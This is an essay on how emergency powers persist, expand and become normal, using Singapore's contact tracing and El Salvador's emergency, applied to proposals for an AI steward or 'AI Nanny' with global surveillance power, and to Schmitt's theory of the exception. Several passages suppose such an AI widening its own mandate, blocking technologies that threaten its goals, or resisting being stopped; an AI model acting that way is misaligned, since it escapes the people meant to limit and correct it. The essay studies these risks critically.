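# Emergency powers, mission creep and whether a mandate to prevent catastrophe stays limited

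## What emergency powers are and how a limited mandate can fail

Emergency powers let a government do things that ordinary law forbids, such as holding people longer before a judge sees them, banning assemblies or ruling by decree. The government may use them only to deal with an exceptional danger, such as a war, an insurrection, an epidemic or an earthquake, and they are supposed to lapse when the danger ends. Lawyers and political theorists have long disagreed about how well these limits hold. Their disagreement is now relevant to a proposal to give a very capable AI system the task of preventing civilizational catastrophe, along with the power to do it, and to confine the system to that task.

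### A contact-tracing programme in Singapore

Singapore's contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic is a small case that illustrates most of the problem. In March 2020 the government released TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which users had been near its owner, so that health officials could find the contacts of an infected person. In June it added a token that did the same job. The government promised to use the data only to contain the virus, as Bloomberg News reported in *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). In November 2020, 68 percent of Singaporeans had high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, according to a survey cited in *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

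On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that he had overlooked this law when he gave his earlier assurances: "I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke". By then 78 percent of residents had joined the programme. It had exceeded its limits, though on the minister's account nobody had decided to enlarge it. The police already had a general power to obtain data before the pandemic, and that power applied to the new records as soon as they existed.

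Parliament then narrowed the breach without closing it. Under the bill that Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, described in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), public agencies could use personal tracing data only for contact tracing or for investigating seven categories of serious offence, whatever any other law allowed. An official who misused the data risked a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Some members wanted more. They asked the government to add offences such as outrage of modesty, and the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) replied that the data would indeed help solve those crimes but that they ranked below the seven categories in seriousness. Any later addition would have to come back to parliament, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. The ministry also disclosed that the police had asked for the data once,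 after a murder in May 2020, and had got nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app. (CSIS had reported that the data served as evidence in a murder case, which does not fit the ministry's account.)

The act required a minister to name the date after which TraceTogether and SafeEntry were no longer necessary, and Senior Minister Teo Chee Hean chose 5 January 2024. By 1 February officials had deleted the data and dismantled the systems, MDDI announced in *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The only exception is the data from the 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone later challenges the conviction.

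For this power to end on time and serve only its original purpose, someone had to judge that the danger was over, and parliament had to exclude other users who had good reasons of their own. The law gave the first judgement to a minister, a member of the same government that held the power. Parliament barred the use of the data for investigating most crimes but allowed it for the most serious ones. Singapore did better at ending the power than at limiting its use. The power was also easy to give up, since by the ministry's own account the data had been of almost no use to the police.

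### What a state of emergency changes in law

Singapore's parliament settled the matter with a statute about one kind of data, but most governments can also use a much broader power, declaring an emergency. A *state of emergency* is a legal condition, declared by some authority, in which a government gains powers it would otherwise lack or suspends rights it would otherwise have to respect. Theorists use a wider term, *state of exception*, for any suspension of the normal legal order, whether or not a law provides for it, so a general who seizes power and sets the courts aside creates one even without legal authority. A *mandate* is the task, powers and time limit that someone gives to an office or a system. Declaring an emergency is one way of giving a government a mandate.

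About 90 percent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. At least 125 national governments did so on health grounds during the COVID-19 pandemic. France wrote the first modern provisions in 1795, and 171 countries had them by 2013. Only seventeen countries have discarded theirs, and all but Austria have brought them back. Such provisions spread with constitutional government because an absolute monarch does not need them; they make sense only where the executive's power is already limited. The count of provisions leaves out emergency powers that rest on statutes, so it understates what governments can do.

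In 2017, the head of state could declare an emergency under 81 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions, up from 59 percent in 1950. Somewhat more than half of these constitutions required a second body, most often a chamber of the legislature, to approve the declaration. The permitted grounds for an emergency have also expanded. About 7 percent of these constitutions named disasters as a ground in 1950, and about 38 percent did by 2017. About a quarter now accept "general danger", a term that could cover nearly anything.

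Once a state of emergency is in force, the executive can usually restrict movement, assembly and strikes, and censor the press. Often the police can also search homes without a warrant, and the government can use soldiers inside the country. Many heads of state can issue decrees. Some constitutions also protect the government from removal. Under Armenia's 1995 constitution, for example, parliament could not hold a vote of no confidence during an emergency.

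Treaties put some rights out of reach. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state *derogate*, that is, set aside part of its obligations for a time. In *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained the terms. There must be a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and the state must proclaim it officially. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires, in how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. No emergency permits a state to suspend:

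- the right to life, or the bans on torture and slavery
- the ban on imprisoning people because they cannot fulfil a contract
- the rule against punishing acts that were not crimes when people committed them
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The committee added protections that the article does not list, including the right to have a court decide whether a detention is lawful. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is a similar clause. It allows governments to derogate only in a "temporary, limited and supervised manner", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022).

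Constitutions seem to regulate the end of an emergency less carefully than its start. In republican Rome, emergency rule expired automatically after six months. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that in 2017 about 36 percent of modern constitutions both set a fixed period and required the legislature to approve any extension. That was nearly double the share in 1979, but almost two thirds still lacked this protection. Wallace argues in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* that states misuse Article 15 to derogate for long periods in entrenched emergencies. If so, international supervision has not made up for the weak constitutional rules.

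One also cannot tell from a constitution how a government will behave. Bjørnskov and Voigt score each emergency constitution from 0 (the tightest possible limits on the executive) to 1 (no limits). Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. One explanation they consider is that autocrats overstep the written limits without political consequences.

### Persistence, expansion and normalization

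A limited mandate can fail in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

*Persistence* means that emergency powers outlast the danger that justified them. In November 1979 the US president declared a national emergency over Iran "in connection with the hostage crisis", according to a later presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026). The hostages came home in January 1981, but on 3 November 2026 the president extended the emergency for another year. The reasons given in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) were that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the agreements of January 1981 are still being carried out. A separate emergency over Iran dates from 1995.

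*Expansion*, or mission creep, means that officials use emergency powers on targets or for purposes outside the original task. After terrorist attacks, French authorities used state-of-emergency law to impose home curfews on people they suspected of taking part in violence around an international climate summit. The case, *Domenjoud v. France*, appears in the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 15. A defender of the orders could argue that a country on guard against terrorists cannot spare its police for riots. That argument has some force, but it also shows how far a task can expand while everyone involved still describes it the same way.

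*Normalization* means that a government writes emergency powers into ordinary law after the emergency has formally ended. Singapore would have been an example if parliament had kept TraceTogether tokens in use instead of closing the program in 2024, and had left their records available to police under the Criminal Procedure Code. This failure is the hardest to count because a list of emergencies still in force leaves out every government that has lifted its emergency, whether or not it kept the powers.

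Singapore's programme expanded and then ended. El Salvador's state of emergency has gone the other way. The Legislative Assembly first approved it on 27 March 2022, after a wave of killings that the government blamed on gangs. The original decree affected freedom of association, the right to a defence, the limit on detention before a judge sees the prisoner, and the privacy of communications. Later extensions cover only the last three, according to Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026). Yet each extension lasts just 30 days, and on 24 November 2026 deputies voted for the 57th, by 57 votes to one, as Diario Digital Cronio reported in *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). On paper the emergency has become longer and narrower. (How widely the police use the remaining powers is another matter; the government counts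 more than 93,000 arrests.)

El Salvador's time limit works as written. It is a *sunset clause*, a provision under which a power expires on a set date unless someone renews it, and the power has been renewed every month. Whether this amounts to persistence depends on whether the danger has passed, which the two sides dispute. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports that the government points to 1,377 days without a homicide during the current administration, but argues that gang networks survive, communicate by encrypted messages and try to recruit minors. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has asked for an end to the continued use of the measure and has drawn attention to complaints of arbitrary detention. The days without killings might mean that the emergency has succeeded and can end, or that it is working and must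 continue. Any preventive power has this difficulty, because the absence of a disaster does not show why it did not happen.

### The AI steward

The difficulty is greatest in the proposal for an *AI steward*, a hypothetical AI system with enough surveillance and enforcement power to prevent civilizational catastrophe. The main reason for wanting something like it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that some level of technology devastates civilization by default unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Much of the proposal's appeal is that the steward's mandate would be limited. It would stop someone from releasing an engineered plague, for example, but leave people's religion, politics and petty crimes alone.

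Such a mandate differs from a state of emergency in how it starts and whether it ends. Somebody always declares an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2015), in a draft of *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, note that a constitution could trigger one automatically, for instance after an earthquake above 6 on the Richter scale, but they know of no such mechanism. A steward that detected threats and acted on them unprompted would come close to being an automatic trigger. Emergency law also assumes a normal state of affairs to return to, and the UN Human Rights Committee makes that return the main objective of any derogation. But people do not unlearn how to make a dangerous thing, so the danger the steward guards against might never pass. Its mandate would then have no time limit, and would stay limited only if its purpose did not expand.

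The historical part of the question about such a steward is how often governments have kept emergency powers, turned them to other uses or given them up, and which limits made a difference. Another part is conceptual. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception. If whoever holds the power must also judge when the danger is over, it is unclear what a rule about ending the power could add, and more cases will not settle that. The third part is whether an AI system with a narrow task would have reasons to seek wider powers, and whether its makers could build it to stop when they tell it to. The record of governments is only a loose guide to this part, because officials have careers, budgets and elections to think about, and an AI system might have none of these. There would still be people around the system who wanted to use its records, as the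 police did in Singapore.

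## The case for a steward with a limited mandate

Defenders of a steward start from a kind of danger that the threat of punishment cannot prevent. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest account of it. In Bostrom's scheme, AI sorts surveillance video and human officers decide how to respond. He therefore does not propose a steward as such, but anyone who does needs his argument.

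Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines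 devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Why deterrence would fail

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found an easier way to make a bomb, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could not have kept the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered it. It also could not have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries.

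A government could threaten bomb-makers with terrible penalties, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. Some would act from ideological hatred, others for revenge or extortion, out of delusion, or just to see what happened. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them destroyed a city, catching them all afterwards would make little difference. A biological weapon might require far fewer people. If five semi-skilled people could, in a year, make an agent that kills billions after a single release, one such group would be enough. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

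An alternative is to reduce the number of people who want to do such things. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the new technology will be. It might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities are spread evenly over three powers of ten, that saves civilization in about a tenth of the cases, or about a twentieth if they are spread over six.

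That leaves preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them when they begin to prepare. This applies to dangers that individuals or small groups create. Bostrom also describes technologies that would reward a state for striking first, harms that build up from many small acts, such as a much worse version of global warming, and accidents that nobody foresees. Watching individuals does little to prevent a first strike, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make wars between states worse. For those cases he wants global governance strong enough to bind states. A steward with a mandate to prevent every kind of civilizational catastrophe would therefore need power over governments as well as private individuals, which is already a very large remit.

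### A surveillance system on standby

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways someone could use the system.

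He does not estimate what this would cost, but says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. At that price, he adds, the system would plausibly save money even without counting its use against catastrophes, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This is a problem for anyone who wants a limited mandate, because the savings come from using the system against thieves and muggers, whom a steward confined to catastrophe would leave alone. A government that kept the system to its narrow task would give up those savings every year.

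Bostrom claims a narrow scope for his argument. He says it supports the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority of the population (elsewhere he says more than 99 percent) very strongly condemns, and other kinds of state power only so far as they help to create this one. A global institution would also have a narrow task. It would need to settle only those disputes between states that could end in devastation, and could leave trade or migration alone.

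Under this limit, a system that suppressed whatever 99 percent of people condemn would still have a much wider task than preventing catastrophe, because nearly everyone condemns murder and rape, which do not threaten civilization. The limit also applies to the system's justification, but the cameras would work equally well against something that only 60 percent of people disliked. Nor does limiting the purpose limit the means. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that did so would still be pursuing the original purpose.

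Bostrom gives two reasons not to wait for a hypothetical danger to appear before acting. First, states are slow to cooperate even against dangers they all acknowledge. They lived with the threat of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament. Second, the warning might be very short. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger worked out how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale, the world would have days or hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

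Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. A government would have the cameras, software and officers, but would turn on the full system only when a black ball appeared. An emergency power in a constitution also exists before anyone needs it, but it only gives a government permission to act. The government must still find the police and equipment, which the standby system would already include. Bostrom accepts that the system could make oppression more likely, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the hands of someone panicked, malicious or overconfident.

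Bostrom suggests *structured transparency* as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision, with names and faces removed where possible. A police demand like the one for Singapore's contact-tracing records would then fail unless the other parties agreed to release the data. This is better protection than a minister's promise, but it lasts only while the parties stay independent, and a legislature that wanted the data could order them all to consent or replace them. Bostrom claims only that such a system might be "somewhat resistant" to other uses, and he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He adds that the system might have flaws that appear only after it has run normally for a while, or might inspire copies elsewhere without the same protections.

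He also argues that the risk is worth accepting because people will build surveillance systems anyway, and a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, but it assumes that careful people will still be running the project when a panic comes.

Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason in favour of strong surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether these powers would be desirable overall. He says he has written little about their difficulties and almost nothing about their dangers, but that this does not mean he thinks the objections are weak.

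### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) goes further and would put an AI in charge. He worries about the Singularity, when self-improving AI transforms the world in ways nobody can predict. He argues that people cannot halt technology, that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that human institutions will increasingly fail to keep watch. Nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably be good for humanity. He thinks a mildly superhuman one, about as far above people as people are above apes, should be much easier to build, and that it could keep order while researchers work on the harder problem. He calls the system a nanny because he wants it to restrain technology only temporarily, as a nanny watches over children only until they grow up.

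The nanny would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a very large number of robots. Its makers would program it with goals of roughly these kinds:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly
- a duty to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of such things as food, water, housing and computers
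- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand
- a duty to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

This mandate goes well beyond preventing catastrophe. Ending disease and scarcity would involve the nanny in farming, medicine, construction and the distribution of goods, and each task would give it a reason to supervise people who threaten nobody. The duty to block threatening technologies broadens the mandate further, because it covers any technology that endangers the nanny's work, whether or not it endangers civilization. That could include software that hides private conversations from the nanny's microphones, a weapon that a country wants for its own defence, or a rival system for distributing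 food that disrupts the nanny's own. None of this would be mission creep in the usual sense, because the original instructions are already this broad.

Goertzel's majority rule is a weaker check than Bostrom's. Bostrom argues only for suppressing acts that almost everyone condemns, while Goertzel's nanny could do anything that a strong majority would not oppose. It could act against the wishes of 40 percent of humanity, and it would have to estimate for itself what people would think of plans they had not heard about.

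Goertzel answers the fear that the nanny would become a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" is "a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems". A system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them with selfish ones. This answers the worry that an AI would grow greedy, but it leaves open whether an AI that kept its goals would seek more power to achieve them.

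He is more open about possible mistakes. He says that stating the nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and accepts that the nanny might misread even its duty to listen to criticism. The makers might also build in a secret override so that it obeyed only them. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely, and adds that anyone suspected of having such an override would risk capture and torture by others who wanted the password. When he imagines someone finding a fatal flaw just after the launch, too late to undo it, he replies only "Oops". He argues that the plan is better than the alternatives but doesn't claim that it is safe.

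The time limit is also looser than the word "nanny" suggests. After 200 years, the nanny would hand over power to another AI, so people would not get back control. Goertzel says the number is somewhat arbitrary. If researchers solved the hard problem after 20 years, people would have to wait another 180. If they had still not solved it after 200, one option would be to launch the nanny again for a couple of centuries. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) includes a version that would forestall the Singularity "eternally".

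### Smaller mandates

Other proposals try to make the task smaller. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would have no duty to feed or cure people, and it would do nothing about an engineered plague, so it would leave most of Bostrom's problem unsolved. The task is also larger than it sounds. To be sure that nobody was building a rival, the gatekeeper might have to watch every large computer and everyone who could program one, and it would have to continue for as long as people knew how to build AI.

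Alexey Turchin, who writes about global risks, would make the system less capable instead, because he thinks Goertzel's superintelligent nanny would be hard to control. His "AI police" would use narrow AI, software that does only particular tasks, to predict what dangerous people will do and stop them. He expects a nuclear superpower's intelligence service to gain a decisive advantage with such software and then extend control over anyone who might create an unauthorized general AI.

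Narrow software would probably have no plans of its own, which removes much of the worry about the software itself. But an intelligence service would hold the power, so the history of emergency powers would apply directly. The service would also start with a broader list of targets than the gatekeeper, since Turchin includes potential terrorists as well as the builders of AI. He notes that China already uses a similar but more limited system to prevent ordinary crime.

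### Whether a safe nanny is easier to build

Goertzel's plan depends on a nanny being significantly easier to build than a fully trustworthy superintelligence. If it is not, the nanny cannot give people more time to solve the harder problem. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute that a nanny would be easier, suggesting that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest.

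Goertzel's best answer is that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping its goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and that the nanny avoids this because its makers forbid it to redesign itself. This removes part of the problem, but someone must still specify what counts as a threat and how much interference is acceptable, and must make sure that a system more intelligent than its overseers has understood these instructions. The inhibition against self-modification is itself a goal that the makers would have to instil. A mistake in the nanny could also do as much harm as a mistake in the final system, since the nanny would control the world for two centuries.

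Goertzel expects little trouble with designs in which programmers write out the goals explicitly, and more with an AI whose designers poorly understand its inner workings. Today's leading systems are closer to the second case, because they are large neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training. This makes Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection stronger than it would be if AI had developed as Goertzel expected.

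### Whether the danger requires so much surveillance

One can accept that some technologies are extremely dangerous and still doubt that the answer is to watch everyone. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that Bostrom's image of drawing inventions from an urn makes invention look too random, and he suggests adding to Bostrom's policies. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map which ones lead to which, find the dangerous branches in advance and steer away from them. He compares this to the way a good mechanic can repair a car without monitoring every part, by knowing how the parts fit together and which tend to fail.

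Such a map would be useful even if incomplete, since it would let a government watch a few laboratories more closely instead of whole populations. But it would also tell an attacker where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself produce hazardous information. The map also would not help much against a black ball from an unexpected combination of harmless techniques.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism radicalizes many of the people who might use a black ball. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to control. Closer policing would make a society more totalitarian, which would lead more people to hate the world and governments to respond with still more policing. A novel is weak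 evidence for how often this happens. Under Bostrom's assumption about powers of ten, doubling the apocalyptic residual would also raise the risk only slightly, by about as much as halving it would lower it. The effect would matter more if a particular weapon required a known number of attackers and the world were close to having that many. Ćirković allows that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

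A steward may also be less necessary if defences improve. Better vaccines, protective equipment and air filters could make an engineered disease much less deadly without anyone monitoring the public. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once people can prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, but he warns that there may never be an adequate defence against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones. The case for a steward is strongest for a technology that is cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against. Nobody has shown that such a technology exists, although Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on identifying one in advance.

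In the meantime, Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous pathogens and keep better track of key materials. Powers like these apply to a few thousand workplaces and would be of little use against thieves or protesters. But Bostrom cautions that they protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

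## Schmitt: whoever decides on the exception decides when it ends

Bostrom and Goertzel both want to limit an enormous power to a stated purpose. Someone would then have to judge, case by case, whether a danger falls within that purpose and when it has passed. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), the German jurist who defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception, thought no rule could settle such questions in advance. Scholars call his view *decisionism*, the idea that a legal order ultimately rests on someone's decision rather than on a rule. If he was right, whoever holds a mandate that lasts "until the danger is over" decides when it ends.

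### From rules to the person who decides

Schmitt set out the argument in *Political Theology* (1922), which George Schwab translated into English. He begins by arguing that rules work only under certain conditions. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos," he writes. For example, a law that requires the police to bring a prisoner before a judge within two days assumes that the courts are open, the roads are passable and the police still take orders. In a civil war all of these assumptions may fail, and the law would give no useful guidance.

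He argues that legislators cannot fix this by writing rules for chaos, because they cannot foresee the details of an extreme emergency or list what someone will have to do to end it. At most, a constitution can specify who may act. If no other body can check that person, he is the sovereign, because he decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it. The sovereign stands outside the normal legal order but still belongs to it, because it is his decision whether to suspend the whole constitution.

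In his introduction, Schwab lists three questions that Schmitt raised about any emergency: who may decide that it exists, who may choose the measures, and who may conclude that order has returned. Schmitt gives all three decisions to the same person. He starts from the premise that laws work only in a normal situation. Someone must therefore find that the situation is normal before they can apply again, and Schmitt calls sovereign whoever "definitely decides whether this normal situation actually exists". An official who must give up his powers "once order returns" therefore judges for himself whether it has returned, and he breaks the rule only if he keeps his powers after admitting that it has.

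According to *Carl Schmitt's definition of sovereignty as authorized leadership* (Brännström, 2016), Schmitt considered such a decision legal if the authorized person made it, and he left no room for anyone to question its accuracy afterwards. An ordinary judge can also make a binding mistake, but a higher court can usually correct it, whereas Schmitt's sovereign has no one above him.

Hoelzl and Ward's *Translators' Introduction* to Schmitt's *Dictatorship* traces the idea to a dispute among German lawyers early in the twentieth century over what a judge should do when no existing rule fits the case. One school let the judge rely on his own understanding, guided by law and custom. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wanted judgments to follow from existing laws alone. Schmitt extended the problem of gaps in private law to the constitution. The stakes are much higher there, because a president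 may use the army to fill a gap, whereas a judge who fills one in contract law settles a single dispute.

### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

A year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt had distinguished two kinds of dictator in a way that leaves more room for limits. A *commissarial dictator* holds a commission from someone else to deal with a particular danger, and suspends parts of the constitution to protect it. A *sovereign dictator* aims to abolish the existing constitution, and rules until a new one takes effect. He claims to act for the people, whose power to make a constitution (their *constituent power*) no constitution can limit. In a 1926 encyclopedia article, which Endnotes has published in English, Schmitt gave the French National Assembly of 1848 as an example of sovereign dictatorship, along with the assembly that governed Germany in 1919 until the Weimar constitution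 came into force.

Both kinds are meant to be temporary. A dictatorship that does not aim to make itself unnecessary is, in Schmitt's words, "an arbitrary despotism". But outsiders can much more easily tell when a commissarial dictatorship should end, because they know what the old constitution looked like when it was working. The sovereign dictator waits for conditions that have never existed. In his 1926 article, Schmitt describes a revolutionary party that governs provisionally until the people can freely express their will, and notes that the party itself decides when that time has come.

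Commissarial dictatorship can turn into sovereign dictatorship because Schmitt defines the commission as letting the dictator do whatever the situation requires. If he finds that the danger has grown, his powers grow with it, and nobody has to amend the commission. He may then conclude that the constitution is part of the danger, perhaps because its parliament cannot form a majority, and that restoring it would bring the crisis back. From then on he is protecting the state by replacing its constitution, though he may still use the old title, as Sulla did when he became dictator of Rome in 82 BC with no fixed term. Hoelzl and Ward name two signs that emergency rule is becoming unlimited: one agent takes over the legislative, executive and judicial powers, and a fixed period becomes indefinite.

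Schmitt's own position moved in the same direction. He starts *Dictatorship* by distinguishing dictatorship from Caesarism, the personal rule of a popular leader, but the chapter *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2013) argues that he was blurring the two by the end of the book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, during the final crisis of the Weimar Republic he toyed with the idea that the president should become something close to a sovereign dictator and give Germany a more authoritarian constitution.

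### Article 48

Schmitt interpreted Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which allowed the president to take the "necessary measures" to restore public security and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered, using the armed forces if he had to. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven listed articles on basic rights. He had to tell the Reichstag, the national parliament, about his measures at once and withdraw them if it demanded this.

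Most constitutional lawyers took the list as a limit on the president's power, meaning he could set aside those seven articles and no others. Schmitt disagreed, partly on historical grounds. Schwab explains that two committees had separately drafted the sentence about measures and the sentence about rights, and that the constitution's framers later rearranged the first because they did not want it to open with armed force. Schmitt concluded that the first sentence granted a general power and that the second restricted only its use to suspend basic rights. In his view, this left the president free to take other measures, such as removing the ministers of a German state, as a commissioner did in Saxony in 1923.

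He also thought his opponents' reading defeated the purpose of the article. In 1928 he complained that they treated every clause of the constitution as untouchable, so that the sentence making Germany a republic had the same protection as one about officials' access to personal records. A president who had to respect all 181 articles might be unable to save the constitution as a whole. This is a reasonable point about trivial clauses, but someone must decide which clauses are trivial, and on Schmitt's reading the president would decide that too.

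The article called for a further law to set out the details and limits of these powers. Schmitt noted in 1926 that parliament had still not passed one, and that the president's powers were therefore much wider than those a typical emergency law grants. According to Hoelzl and Ward, he warned that the delay made unlimited rule possible.

Article 48 let the president start an emergency and the Reichstag end it, a division that cannot fully succeed according to Schmitt's theory. Schmitt acknowledged this division in *Political Theology*, but argued that only the conditions for using the power followed the liberal pattern of mutual control, while the power itself was unlimited. Another part of the constitution also weakened the division by letting the president dissolve the Reichstag, which was supposed to be able to overrule him.

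### Kelsen and the guardian of the constitution

Kelsen was Schmitt's main opponent because he denied that a legal order needed a sovereign. In his theory, a legal rule gets its validity from a higher rule, and the state is the legal order as a whole. Schmitt replied that this hides the problem, because lawyers who say that the legal system suspends itself in an emergency must explain how a rule can stop applying in a case that it cannot define beforehand.

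By 1931 the two men were arguing about the practical question of who should protect the constitution from people who violate it. In *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Schmitt chose the president. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he opposed giving the task to a constitutional court because a court that stuck to clear cases would be little help in a crisis. If it went beyond them, it would be deciding what kind of political community the Germans were, which he thought only the people had the right to do.

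Kelsen answered in the same year with *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* His main objection was that nobody should judge his own case. A government is among the bodies most likely to break a constitution, so a president with emergency powers is a poor choice to rule on whether he has exceeded them. Kelsen also rejected Schmitt's picture of courts. He argued that all judges make some choices when they apply a general rule, so a constitutional dispute can still be fit for a court even if the answer is partly political.

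Schmitt was right that a constitutional court makes political choices, but the president makes them too, so this is no reason to prefer the president. Kelsen's objection requires only that the court be a different body from the one whose conduct it reviews, not that it be neutral or wise.

### Whether one person must answer all three questions

Schmitt's argument is strongest about the content of emergency measures, because nobody can list them all in advance. But people can still write rules about who decides, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its first objection on this point. Legal systems contain rules of competence, which assign decisions to particular bodies. Without knowing what the emergency will be, a constitution's drafters can let a president declare it, let ministers and police use the powers, and let a legislature or a court end it. Schmitt's own text allows for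 this, since he says the sovereign's identity is clear *if* his actions are not subject to controls.

Schmitt takes one of his replies from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who thought it absurd for a prince to need a senate's consent before suspending the law, because prince and people would then take turns ruling. Schmitt admired Bodin for settling the matter by making sovereignty indivisible. But taking turns is absurd only to someone who already accepts that sovereignty cannot be divided, and a person who wants to limit emergency power may be happy for different bodies to prevail at different times.

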